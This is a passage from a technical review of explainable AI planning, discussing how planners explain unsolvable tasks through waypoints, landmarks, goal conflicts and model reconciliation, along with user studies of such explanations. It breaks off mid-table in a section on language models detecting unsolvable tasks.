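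Their main example is a rover on a grid of 25 cells, numbered row by row. It starts in cell 11, and in the thesis's version it has to collect a soil sample in cell 1 and a rock sample in cell 24 before reaching its base in cell 25. Craters and mountains block some cells. Some routes to the base skip cell 24, so the thesis adds a rule that the program should consider only paths that visit the required sites. The method finds that every such path visits cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13, 14 and 24, in that order.

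The battery starts with 10 units of charge. It loses charge at a rate of 1 in ordinary cells, 2 where the rover takes a sample and 3 on slopes. If the rover spends one unit of time in each cell, we can follow its charge by hand:

| Cell | Charge on arrival | Charge needed to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (start) | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 (soil sample) | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 (slope) | 5 | 3 |
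| 8 (slope) | 2 | 3 |

The rover runs out of charge in cell 8, so the program reports cell 13 as the first unreachable waypoint.

Sarwar and Ray expect an engineer to conclude from this answer that the battery can't get the rover over the two slopes before cell 13. An engineer with the map and the drain rates could probably work this out, but someone who didn't know about the slopes might look for an obstacle in cell 13, even though nothing is wrong with the cell itself. Sreedharan and colleagues' method would deal with this by also telling the user about the battery. Sarwar and Ray did not test their explanations with users.

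### How informative the waypoints are

Sarwar and Ray tested nine tasks, each with two limits on plan length. The slowest explanation took 25 seconds. The table gives the thesis's results for five of the tasks, and its waypoint counts include the start and the goal.

| Task | Limit on actions | Paths | Waypoints | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 15 | 244 | 10 | 0.5 |
| | 20 | 20,477 | 10 | 3.6 |
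| Car in a city | 10 | 468 | 4 | 0.7 |
| | 15 | 92,172 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Warehouse, 8 × 8 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 1.4 |
| | 17 | 10,214 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 10 | 12 | 2 | 11 | 4.1 |
| | 15 | 78 | 8 | 25.1 |
| Point robot | 10 | 2,325 | 2 | 0.4 |
| | 15 | 149,733 | 2 | 3.4 |

In six of the nine tasks, the program reported a location between the start and the goal. These were the rover, the city and four warehouses, all of which Sarwar and his colleagues had designed. In the other three, the first unreachable waypoint was the goal itself, so the explanation added nothing. Those three, the point robot, a water tank and a nuclear reactor, came from existing tests for safety verification.

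The difference is mainly in the maps. A robot in a warehouse with blocked cells often has to go through a particular gap, whereas the point robot can choose among many routes that share only their ends. Sreedharan and colleagues' method can handle some cases with many routes, because its landmarks may have the form "A or B". A subgoal such as "the robot is in cell 4 or cell 7" can hold for every plan even when no single cell is on every route.

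The longest common subsequence can also miss some waypoints. If some paths visit A before B and the rest visit B before A, both locations are on every path, but a common subsequence may contain only one of them.

Other waypoints exist only because of the limit on plan length. In the 8 × 8 warehouse, raising the limit from 12 actions to 17 reduced the number of waypoints from nine to three, because the robot could then detour around the other six. A user told that the robot "must" go through one of those six would be misled unless they also knew about the limit. In these tests, the first unreachable waypoint was the same for both limits, so the explanation didn't change.

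The limit also determines how much work the program has to do. In the city task, raising the limit by five actions increased the number of paths from 468 to over 92,000 and memory use from 10 megabytes to more than a gigabyte.

A simpler method can find the waypoints that plans of any length must pass through. A program removes one location from the map at a time and checks whether a path to the goal remains. If none does, every path goes through that location. Sarwar and Ray discuss such points but consider the standard algorithm for finding them insufficient, partly because it doesn't put them in order. But the program can also work out the order, because when it removes a waypoint, the waypoints it can still reach from the start are the ones that come earlier. This method takes only polynomial time and avoids listing the paths, although it would need an extension for tasks with required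 stops.

### What a bounded search can prove

Sarwar and Ray call a task unsolvable if it has no plan within a limit on the number of actions. When BACH finds that the rover can't reach cell 13, the rover can't get there within that limit. In some tasks a longer plan might work, for example one with more visits to a charging station.

In classical planning, a high enough limit would settle the question, since a task has only finitely many states. A hybrid task can have infinitely many, because a battery's charge, for example, can take any value within a range. No general formula can give a high enough limit for the systems that BACH handles. If one existed, a program could decide an undecidable question by searching up to that limit.

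The thesis describes a second way to check that no plan exists, which also works for many systems with more complicated equations. It uses the program dReach, which loosens every condition in the task by a small amount δ, such as 0.01. The loosened task allows everything the original allows and slightly more, so if it has no plan with up to *k* steps, the original doesn't either. If the loosened task does have a plan, the original may or may not have one. Loosening the conditions makes the question decidable for each *k*, but a negative answer doesn't rule out longer plans.

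In one of the thesis's examples, a car must travel at least 30 units of distance in 50 units of time and finish at a standstill. If the user asks for a plan without braking, the planner finds none. A bounded check can confirm that no such plan exists up to a chosen number of steps, but the thesis acknowledges that this gives no insight into why.

A person can quickly see that without braking, the car's speed never falls, so the car can't stop once it has started moving. This argument covers plans of any length. Like the certificates for classical tasks, it describes a set of states that the car can never leave, in which it is moving and not slowing down. It also gives the user an unreachable subgoal, coming to rest after setting off. The waypoint method can't find this subgoal if the automaton has only one location for driving, because the car is in that location whether it is speeding up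 or slowing down.

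## Whether an explanation must start from what the user expected

The car that must finish at a standstill has a plan if it is allowed to brake. It has no plan only because the user asked for one without braking, so any explanation of why there is no plan has to mention that request.

A program can compute certificates, excuses and goal conflicts from the planning task alone, so two people who enter the same task get the same explanation, whatever they expected. Other researchers object that such an explanation may answer a question the user didn't ask. Their methods need either the user's foil or an estimate of what the user believes.

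### What people ask about plans

To find out what people want to know, Krarup and colleagues showed three animated plans to 15 people with no background in planning. In the first, a family crosses a river, with restrictions on sailing the boat. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and in the third, a robot arranges objects on a grid. The participants rewatched each video and wrote down questions until they had no new ones. They could ask anything about the first video, but only about particular decisions or actions in the other two. Together they asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 "what" and 5 "how".

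Krarup and colleagues then sorted the questions by the contrast they drew:

| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan include this action, rather than leave it out? | 75 |
| Why does it use this action here, rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why does it leave this action out, rather than include it? | 17 |
| Why does this action happen at this time, rather than another? | 14 |
| Why do these two actions come in this order, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
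| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

By this count, 151 questions (89.9%) were contrastive. However, the figure depends heavily on how the researchers treated unstated foils. If someone asked only why the plan included an action, the researchers supplied the foil "rather than not including it", which makes almost any "why" question about an action contrastive. People named another action that they had expected instead in only 35 questions, about a fifth. For example, one person asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

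The study also provides little evidence about unsolvable tasks, because every participant had watched a plan that worked. Someone who hears that no plan exists has no actions to question. They may also know less about the task than the participants, who had received a detailed description of each scenario. Krarup and colleagues recount that users of newly introduced planning software for automated drilling first asked general questions to check that they understood the model, and only later asked about particular actions. They also cite a 2018 study by Penney and colleagues in which people assessed a program playing the video game StarCraft. Over 70% of their questions were "what" questions, mostly about information the players couldn't see. An owner whose robot can't get into room 1 may likewise begin by asking which doors are locked.

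### Planning again with the user's suggestion

Krarup and colleagues write the user's foil in the same language as the task, so that an ordinary planner can plan again with it. If the user asks why the plan leaves out an action, the program adds a fluent that only this action makes true, and makes that fluent a goal. If the user asks why the plan includes an action, the program forbids that action with a fluent that works like "stairs unused". To replace one action with another, the program keeps the plan up to that point, carries out the user's action, and plans from there.

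A user's suggestion can leave a solvable task with no plan. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. A robot can put a pallet down only on a shelf that a robot has set up, and it can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. In the original plan, Jerry picks up the first pallet while Tom sets up the shelf where the second pallet is. The user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet instead. If Tom did, both robots would be carrying pallets and no shelf would be set up, so neither could ever put its pallet down.

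The user's question, "Why not do it my way?", has now become a question about why no plan exists. Krarup and colleagues' program only reports that it found no plan and leaves the user to work out why. They suggest that a later version could loosen the user's constraint until it finds a plan, then identify what the constraint had prevented.

The answer also depends on how the program interprets the suggestion. It is impossible under one reading, but the user may only have meant that Tom should load the second pallet at some point. Tom can do that by setting up both shelves first and then coming back for the pallet, which takes three and a half minutes longer than the original plan.

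A program can also follow a suggestion too literally. When a user asked why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the new plan had Tom set up the shelf, but neither robot used it. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, requiring the suggested action to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately pick it up again.

When the planner finds no plan for the user's suggestion, it may have run out of time. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 competition tasks and usually allowed three minutes for each. The planner failed on 86 of them. The researchers had replaced any question that provably made its task unsolvable, so nobody knows which of these 86 suggestions were impossible and which were only hard to plan for. Telling the user that one of them won't work would therefore be a guess.

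In a second study, 20 volunteers questioned the warehouse plan. All of them could compare the original plan with the new one, but only half saw the differences marked in colour and the costs highlighted. Those participants asked an average of 5.1 questions, against 3.7 in the other group, and were more satisfied with the explanations, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3. (The paper defines 5 as strong disagreement but interprets a 4 as "somewhat agree", so one of these is presumably a slip.) Both groups received answers based on their own foils, so the study tested how to display such answers, not whether an explanation should start from a foil. Some participants wanted more than a comparison, such as the reasoning behind an action.

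### Explaining why the user's advice fails

Sreedharan and colleagues go further and explain why no plan follows the user's suggestion. They treat a suggestion as advice that divides plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones. As Eifler does with wishes about how a plan unfolds, they turn the advice into an automaton and build it into the task, so only plans that follow the advice reach the goal.

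Much everyday advice can be expressed in a simpler form, a partial plan, which lists some actions that the full plan must contain and may specify which come first. In the rover example, after the rover reports that its task is impossible, the operator asks, "Why don't you collect the rock sample from P4", and asks the same about the soil sample from P7. The partial plan consists of these two actions in either order.

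The program adds the advice to every version of the task in its lattice. Versions with fewer facts still have fewer conditions, so the method for finding an unreachable subgoal works as before.

Telling the operator that rough ground keeps the rover from P4 answers their question, but it may not explain why the whole task is impossible. If there were another rock at P5, behind equally rough ground, the operator would probably suggest that one next. An explanation that didn't start from the operator's suggestion would have to cover both rocks at once.

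A user's suggestion does help in deciding what to say first, though. In the Keys task, the obstacles form a circle, so nothing in the task determines where an explanation should begin. An owner who asks "Why don't you fetch key 1 from room 2?" seems to think that the robot can get into room 2, so the answer should begin with the lock on door 2. An owner who asks why the robot doesn't unlock door 2 already knows about that lock and needs to hear where key 2 is. Either owner needs to hear about the whole circle only to understand why every suggestion fails, rather than just their own.

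### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A foil shows what the user expected but not why. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) look for the reason in the user's model of the task. They argue that a planner that justifies a plan only in terms of its own model is delivering a soliloquy, because the user's model may differ. In their view, an explanation should correct the differences that matter between the two models.

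Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive to another place and put the block down, and will wonder why the plan also includes tucking in the arm. The only correction they need is that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in.

In general, let Mᴿ be the robot's model, Mᴴ the user's model and π the robot's plan, which is the cheapest one in Mᴿ. The shortest explanation turns Mᴴ into a model M′ in which π is also the cheapest plan, with as few corrections as possible:

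minimise |M′ Δ Mᴴ| subject to C(π, M′) = C\*(M′).

Here M′ Δ Mᴴ is the set of entries on which the two models differ, C(π, M′) is the cost of π in M′, and C\*(M′) is the lowest cost of any plan in M′. Each correction must bring the user's model closer to the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the robot could choose explanations that are false according to its own model.

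If the task is unsolvable, there is no plan π to justify. The aim is instead to reach a model M′ that has no plan, so that the user and the robot agree that the task is unsolvable. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, allows this by describing a general form of reconciliation in which both sides have to agree on some property of the decision. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* applies the idea to unsolvable tasks with continuous quantities. Its method examines paths to the goal, uses linear programming to find small groups of conditions that contradict each other, and bases the explanation on them.

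A short explanation may stop working once the user learns more. Suppose the owner in the Keys task wrongly believes that key 1 is in room 0 and that door 2 is unlocked. If the robot says only that key 1 isn't in room 0, the owner no longer knows of any key to door 1 and accepts that there is no plan. But if they later find out that key 1 is in room 2, they will expect the robot to walk through door 2 and fetch it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. In this case, a monotonic explanation would also say that door 2 is locked.

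The shortest explanations and monotonic ones were both tested on solvable tasks. In Blocksworld, where the two models differed in ten ways, the shortest explanations contained two or three corrections and the monotonic ones three to five. In a delivery domain with five differences, both kinds had to correct four or all five. Finding the shortest explanation can be slow. In one Blocksworld task, increasing the number of differences from three to ten raised the search time from 18 seconds to almost two hours.

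### Three reasons for being puzzled

Users may expect a plan where none exists for at least three reasons, which call for different answers:

| Reason | Example in the Keys task | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The owner doesn't know that the doors have locks | The facts |
| False beliefs | The owner thinks a garden door leads into room 1, but builders have bricked it up | A correction |
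| Consequences not worked out | The owner knows where both keys are but hasn't noticed that each is behind the door the other opens | Help with the reasoning |

Sreedharan and colleagues' lattice can represent an owner who is missing facts, but not one who believes in a garden door that doesn't exist. Each version of the task in the lattice is made by leaving fluents out of the full task. One of these versions matches the beliefs of an owner who has never thought about locks, but none has a garden door into room 1, because leaving out fluents can't add one. The program will tell the owner who believes in the door about the locks and keys, and that owner will reply that the robot should go through the garden.

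Some false beliefs do no harm. For example, an owner who thinks door 2 is unlocked expects the same plan as one who doesn't know it has a lock, and telling either owner that the door is locked helps. False beliefs cause problems when they are about things the explanation never mentions.

Chakraborti and colleagues' search can handle such beliefs because it removes false entries from the user's model as well as adding missing ones. It could tell the owner that the garden door no longer exists. Their experiments didn't test this, because they created each simulated user's model by deleting parts of the real one, so no user believed in anything that wasn't there.

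Model reconciliation can't help with consequences that the user hasn't worked out, because it assumes that the user can plan as well as the planner. If the user's model matches the planner's, there is nothing to correct, so an owner who knows every fact would get no explanation. Krarup and colleagues avoid this assumption by describing the user and the planner each by a model and a planning capability, a function from models to plans. A user and a planner with the same model can then disagree. For the owner who has missed the circle, naming the first step that fails would help more than listing facts they already know.

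The error may also be in the robot's model. If the camera has missed the spare key in room 0, reconciliation will contradict the owner's true belief by saying that there is no such key. This is false but very useful, because the owner can point to the key. An excuse would have revealed the disagreement only if the program had happened to choose a key in room 0 from the possible changes.

### Guessing wrongly or telling everyone the same

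A program can't correct a user's model without knowing what that model is. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the user's model, in the same formal language as its own, though they acknowledge that in practice the robot would have to learn it. Krarup and colleagues treat the user's model as unknown. They point out that even a user's question doesn't reveal it, since the user may be confused, critical of the plan or just curious.

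A wrong guess about what the user expected can make an explanation useless. Suppose the robot assumes the owner thinks key 1 is in room 0, and explains that it isn't. But the owner already knows key 1 is in room 2, and wrongly thinks door 2 is unlocked. The owner learns nothing and still expects the five-step plan. If the robot had described both locks and where both keys are, it would have corrected either mistake.

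Guessing what the user knows makes little sense in the Keys task, because the robot can state all four facts in a sentence or two. Guessing becomes more attractive as the common explanation gets longer. In the Over-tpp domain, for example, the common explanation revealed almost the whole task. A program that knew which few facts a particular user lacked could say much less. One compromise, which Krarup and colleagues attribute to Sreedharan's 2018 work, is to look for an explanation that works for a limited set of possible user models.

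Even an accurate model of what the user expected doesn't fully determine the best explanation. The 2020 survey reports that people value some corrections more than others, even when the corrections are equivalent in theory. A program that only counts corrections would rank them equally.

Language models offer a way to infer what the user believes from the question itself. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do this for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. The user might ask why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model picks out the object and the action, then looks for the point at which the user and the robot disagree:

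1. If the robot's database doesn't contain this kind of object, the robot says that it doesn't know the object.
2. If the robot can in fact carry out the action, it says so.
3. If the robot knows the object but hasn't detected one nearby, it says that it can't see it.
4. If one of the action's preconditions is unmet, it names that precondition. Otherwise, it says that it hasn't learned the action.

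This method assumes that the user believes whatever the question implies and looks for the first of these beliefs that the robot's data contradict. It never builds a complete model of the user.

In tests on a simulated copy of the robot, all of its explanations of undetected objects and 79% of its explanations of unmet preconditions were correct. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's data. The robot's label for a kitchen cabinet was the product name "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. A glossary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. These results come from only 24 recorded situations, each run three times. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

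The method also explains only why a single action is unavailable, not why no sequence of actions reaches a goal. In the Keys task, it could explain that the robot can't unlock door 1 because it isn't holding key 1. It wouldn't explain why the robot can never get that key.

Its main advantage is that the user can reply. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that the drawer is closed, and the robot changes its model. A wrong guess about the user then leads to one more exchange instead of leaving them with a useless answer. But if the user is mistaken, the robot may adopt the mistake. The system checks the camera image when a user says that it has missed an object, but it accepts the user's word when they contradict it about a precondition. If a robot did the same with the garden door, its plan would lead into a brick wall.

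## What people prefer and do when given such explanations

An owner who convinces a robot that the garden door is still there may be very pleased with the conversation, at least until the robot reaches the wall. Liking an explanation is only one of four outcomes that a study could measure. In the Keys task, they might look like this:

| Outcome | Example in the Keys task |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | The owner rates it highly or prefers it to another |
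| Understanding it | The owner correctly predicts that the robot could get in if key 2 were in room 0 |
| Acting better on it | The owner gets the robot into room 1 sooner |
| Accepting the verdict only when it is right | The owner believes the report of "no plan", but not if the camera has missed the spare key |

An explanation that does well on one outcome won't necessarily do well on another. An owner who is told to put key 1 in room 0 can act well without understanding how the keys and locks are arranged, while an owner who does understand the arrangement may still accept a false verdict if they haven't noticed the spare key on the floor.

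### Choosing an explanation for a failed delivery

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited about 120 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to test whether people find an unreachable subgoal meaningful as an explanation. They showed the workers a dialogue between two people, Bob and Alice, about moving a package. In one version, Bob proposes a convoluted plan in which several trucks pass the package along to a train, and Alice asks for it to go by plane instead. This is impossible because the trucks don't have enough fuel to reach the airport. The participants chose among three explanations that Bob could give her.

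In the first study, every option mentioned the limited fuel. One added only the landmark (the package can't get to the airport). Another added the landmark and one failed plan, in which a truck picks up the package and runs out of fuel on the way. The last left out the landmark and described three failed plans. In the second study, that last option described only one failed plan.

The first study had 45 participants, who received $1.25 for ten minutes' work, and the second had 75, who received $1. After removing people who failed a control question, Sreedharan and colleagues kept 39 answers in the first study and reported 60 in the second. The table shows how many people each published percentage represents.

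| Explanation chosen | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark alone | 20 (51%) | 19 (31%) |
| Landmark and one failed plan | 17 (44%) | 27 (44%) |
| Failed plans alone | 2 (5%) | 15 (25%) |

The second column adds up to 61 because the published percentages, 75.4% for the two options with a landmark and 44.2% for the combined option, match 46 and 27 people out of 61 but no whole number of people out of 60.

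Sreedharan and colleagues counted a choice of either of the first two options as support for their hypotheses, so people choosing at random would have supported them 67% of the time. In the first study, 94.8% of participants chose one of these options, about 3.7 standard deviations above chance. In the second, 75.4% did, only about 1.4 standard deviations above chance. Random choices would produce a result at least as favourable as the second study's roughly one time in ten.

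The first study found a stronger preference for landmarks, but its result is harder to interpret. The two options with a landmark were also the shorter ones, so people may not have wanted to read three failed plans. The study's hypothesis was about conciseness. The second study tested the preference for landmarks better because the alternative was a single failed plan, and there the preference was much weaker. This study could even support using failed plans, since 42 of the 61 people chose an option that contained one, almost as many as the 46 who chose an option with a landmark.

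The most popular choice in the second study was both. Later work by the same researchers combines a simplified account of the task with an example of failure. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025), a robot chef can't bake a cake because it has no whisk. The robot leaves out its arm movements and the chance of slipping, tells the user that mixing requires a whisk, and then goes through an imagined attempt that fails at the mixing step. The example is for users who have the relevant facts but can't work out the consequences, like the owner who knows where both keys are.

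The delivery studies measured only preference. Nobody asked the participants whether a truck with more fuel could have reached the airport, or had them plan another delivery. The speakers in the dialogue were also both people, and someone may want a different explanation from a colleague than from a machine. Finally, Alice already had a plan that worked, and only her request for a plane was impossible. An owner whose robot has no plan may want a fuller explanation.

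### Planning with and without goal conflicts

Eifler and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better plans. They first ran a small trial, described in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, with six planning researchers from their own group. The task was to deliver packages with two trucks that had little fuel. Eleven wishes were worth one to three points each, and the best possible plan scored 14. In each round, the participant chose which wishes the plan had to fulfil, and the planner tried to find such a plan.

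Three of the six researchers could ask why a plan left out a wish. All three reached 9 points, after 6.3 rounds on average. Of the other three, one gave up after five rounds, and two used all ten rounds and averaged 8.5 points. Six people are too few to conclude much from the scores. But almost all of them began by choosing wishes that no plan could fulfil together, and most complained that they couldn't ask why their selection was unsolvable, a question the tool could not yet answer.

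In the main study, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues let people ask this question. They recruited crowd workers through Prolific and collected results from 100 people in each of three domains. Transport was about deliveries with limited fuel, Parent's Afternoon about driving a family to its activities on time, and Rovers about collecting data on Mars with limited time and energy. Half of the participants in each domain could ask questions, and the other half had the same tool without explanations. Each goal was again worth a fixed number of points. Participants received £5 and could earn up to £2.50 more for a better plan.

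Participants who asked about a missing goal learned what they would have to give up for it, or that they could add it without giving anything up. If no plan existed, they could see the conflicts among the goals they had chosen.

The table shows the p-values for the difference in average score between the two groups. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

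| Domain | Number of conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's Afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In all three domains, the group with explanations had the higher average throughout, but the advantage was significant only in Transport and Parent's Afternoon. In Rovers, people with explanations progressed faster at first, but the others caught up.

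Eifler and colleagues attribute the weak result in Rovers to the domain's complexity and to people's lack of experience with the tool. They had invited participants back from one domain to the next, and those who returned for Rovers tended to do better than newcomers. The advantage of explanations was larger among returning participants, but still not significant. Because about half of the people took part in all three domains, the domains are not independent tests.

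In Eifler's fuller account of the study, people were more likely to ask a question when the planner found no plan. They asked at least one question in 71% of these cases in Parent's Afternoon, 68% in Transport and 57% in Rovers, compared with 51% to 53% across the domains when it found a plan. This fits the complaints in the first trial and suggests that people want an explanation more when there is no plan than when the plan is disappointing.

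### Did the explanations cause the better plans?

Eifler and colleagues excluded participants in a way that may have favoured the group with explanations. In both groups they removed people who had not done the task properly, but in the group with explanations they also removed anyone who had asked no questions. They removed 31 of the 139 people with access to explanations and 5 of the 92 without. Some of the 31 were probably less motivated, and similar people in the other group would have stayed in. An analysis that kept everyone in their original group would have avoided this problem, but would have measured the benefit of being offered explanations rather than of using them.

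Some of the benefit may also have come from answers that didn't involve a conflict. The planner tried to achieve only the goals that the participant had chosen, so it could easily leave out others that were achievable alongside them. A participant who asked about one of these learned that they could add it. Adding it would raise their score without teaching them which goals conflict. Participants without explanations could find out the same thing only by adding the goal and waiting for a new plan.

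The task also differed from the explanations' intended use, which is to help people who can't put numbers on their preferences. The participants were told how many points each goal was worth, so a planner could have found the best plan without their help. The points gave participants a reason to try hard and made their plans easy to compare. The study therefore shows that explanations can help people find good compromises once they know what each goal is worth, but it doesn't show whether explanations help people decide what they want.

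### Liking an explanation without doing better

Participants rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, in every domain, including Rovers, where they didn't do significantly better than people who had no explanations. A questionnaire alone would have shown the explanations to be equally useful in all three domains. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* found a similar gap between ratings and performance. People rated conversational answers as more helpful than fixed templates but didn't reach significantly better plans with them.

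Eifler and colleagues take the better plans as a sign that people understood the task better, but they didn't test understanding directly. They asked people how confident they were that they knew which goals could be achieved together, and found no clear difference between the groups. Confidence is also a poor measure of understanding, since an explanation could make people less confident by showing them conflicts they had missed.

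*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, reports an earlier version of the study with 40 people per domain and gives some evidence of misunderstanding. Three participants didn't know how to read a conflict. For example, if a conflict consists of taking the friend to the sports centre, the child to the music school and grandma to the supermarket, it may be unclear whether taking the friend rules out one of the other two trips or both. Because conflicts are minimal, giving up either trip is enough to resolve this one. The paper's answer is that a goal excludes all the others, which is right only if it means all of them together. A reader could easily conclude that the parent has to give up both trips.

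In the earlier study, people who asked more questions tended to reach better plans, with a correlation of about 0.3 in each domain. With only 20 people per group, none of these correlations was significant, and people who try harder may both ask more questions and find better plans. A few people hardly used the explanations. One asked questions only when "lost", and another, who doesn't like asking questions, asked none. A system that explains only on request would give such people few or no explanations.

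Eifler and colleagues also asked the participants who weren't given explanations what they would have liked to know. In the main study, 16% of the answers were about conflicts between goals. Another 14% were about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package somewhere for another to pick up. A list of conflicts doesn't answer questions about the rules. In the Keys task, an owner might similarly ask whether the robot can open a door without its key.

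### Understanding why a robot failed

Studies of robots that fail at a single action come closer to measuring understanding. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes an online experiment by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. People watched a robot that had been asked to hand over a cup, but they didn't know the cup was slightly out of reach. The experiment's six versions differed in how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head.

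Viewers of every version thought that the robot should explain itself and found its movements confusing without an explanation. Their questions depended on what they had seen. If the robot kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it was trying to do. If it shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. If it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour. The robot in the Keys task would look like the one that did nothing, because it never takes a first step. Its owner might therefore start by asking whether it had heard the request or was still working on it.

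Wanting an explanation doesn't mean that it will help. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) sets out four levels of explanation for a robot arm that fails to pick up, carry or place an object:

1. The robot shakes its head and offers no words.
2. It names the action that failed and what the person should do.
3. It also gives the cause of the failure.
4. It also mentions the last action that succeeded and describes how to carry out the solution.

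*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) measured whether people could solve such problems and how long they took. They succeeded more often and were faster when the robot gave the cause along with the history of what had worked. The amount of explanation made no difference to their performance when they could see from the start what had gone wrong and what to do. It mattered more when the cause was hidden, such as when an object was too heavy for the arm. Extra information that pointed to neither a cause nor a solution could make people do worse.

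This last finding is a reason to be cautious about answers such as the certificate's list of ten fluents, which points to neither a cause nor a solution. An excuse suggests a solution, much like the second level above, while the landmark and the missing facts together give a cause. However, the robot experiments dealt with one failed action at a time. In the Keys task, the owner has to follow a chain of several actions to see the problem, so the history and cause of a single failure would not be enough.

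*Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018) tested whether people understood robots that used motion to show what they couldn't do and why. Participants first wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do, then rated how well each of four possible goals described its behaviour and ranked the four. A similar test measured whether people recognised the cause, with possible answers such as a mechanical failure or not knowing how to do the task. An owner in the Keys task could take the same kind of test by choosing among several reasons why the robot can't get into room 1. This would reveal a misunderstanding that a rating of helpfulness would miss.

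### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared excuses, goal conflicts, landmarks and proofs on the same unsolvable tasks. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, point out that researchers have not directly compared even the abstraction-based methods with one another. Krarup and colleagues' 2021 description of certificates as "not very satisfying as explanations" is a plausible opinion rather than a test result.

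The 2026 study instead asked people to write explanations themselves. Twenty participants each answered two questions about each of four planning tasks. Every question added a constraint that either made the task's best plan worse or left no plan at all, and participants had to explain why. In three of the eight questions, the constraint made the task unsolvable.

In one scenario, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher, and the constraint allows only a large truck without refrigeration. The truck is too heavy for the bridge, so it has to go past the grocer, which takes 25 minutes, but the meat spoils after 21. A person could blame either the weight limit or the lack of refrigeration, because removing either problem would make the delivery possible.

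Krarup and colleagues measured how much of the difference between two plans a given detail explains. Let *D* be the difference in cost between two plans, π the best plan for the original task, and π*ᶜ* the best plan under the constraint. Leaving out a detail α, such as the weight limit, gives two new plans, π*ₐ* and π*ᶜₐ*. The score for the detail is

Conv = 1 − *D*(π*ₐ*, π*ᶜₐ*) / *D*(π, π*ᶜ*).

The score is 1 if removing the detail gives the two plans the same cost, and 0 if removing it makes no difference. If the constrained task has no plan, the formula assigns it an extremely high plan cost.

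The study found that people explain differences by pointing to details of this kind. One participant said that the rover could collect its data along a certain path but never transmit it, because it could transmit only from a place where the lander was visible. This is close to an explanation by landmark, since the participant named a necessary step that the rover can't carry out and the fact that prevents it. But it could also count as an excuse, because the task would become solvable if the lander were visible from somewhere on the path. The explanations people write may also differ from the ones that help them most as readers.

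A direct comparison would be feasible. Four groups could each receive one kind of explanation and then predict what would happen if someone moved a key or unlocked a door. Detecting an increase from 60% to 80% correct answers between two groups, by the usual statistical standards, would require about 80 people in each group, or 320 in total. Eifler's study of goal conflicts collected 320 sets of results. Landmarks suit the Keys task and goal conflicts suit the parent's evening, so a fair comparison would need tasks of both kinds.

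To test whether people accept the verdict only when it is right, a study would also have to include wrong verdicts. In the delivery dialogues, the plan Alice asked for was impossible, and the conflicts shown to Eifler's participants and the robots' failures were also real. Such studies can't distinguish people who understand the explanation from people who believe whatever they hear. A study could show half of the participants a picture of the Keys task with a spare key to door 1 in room 0 that is missing from the robot's description. An explanation that made both halves equally likely to accept "no plan" would be persuasive without helping anyone notice the mistake. An excuse that mentions a key in room 0 ought to do better here than a certificate, but nobody seems to have tested this.

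## Language models that plan and language models that explain

Many people who want a robot to do something will type the request to a language model and never see a planner. The model may work out the plan itself, in which case it also has to detect when no plan exists, or it may pass the task to a planner and put the result into words. These roles need different skills, and researchers have tested them separately.

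### Models that have to notice for themselves

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) gave language models 50 planning tasks in ordinary English. Each task also had a formal version, hidden from the models, that let a program check every action they proposed. Ten of the tasks had no solution. The researchers made these by slightly changing solvable tasks, for example by removing the only truck in the city where a package had to arrive.

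In the offline setting, a model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online setting, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the situation at any point, but an impossible action ended the attempt. The study tested four models, each with six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online. Across the resulting 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, the models identified the task as unsolvable in 32 (8.9%).

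| Model | Solvable tasks solved offline, best prompt | Unsolvable tasks recognised offline (of 60) | Unsolvable tasks recognised online (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 4 | 0 |
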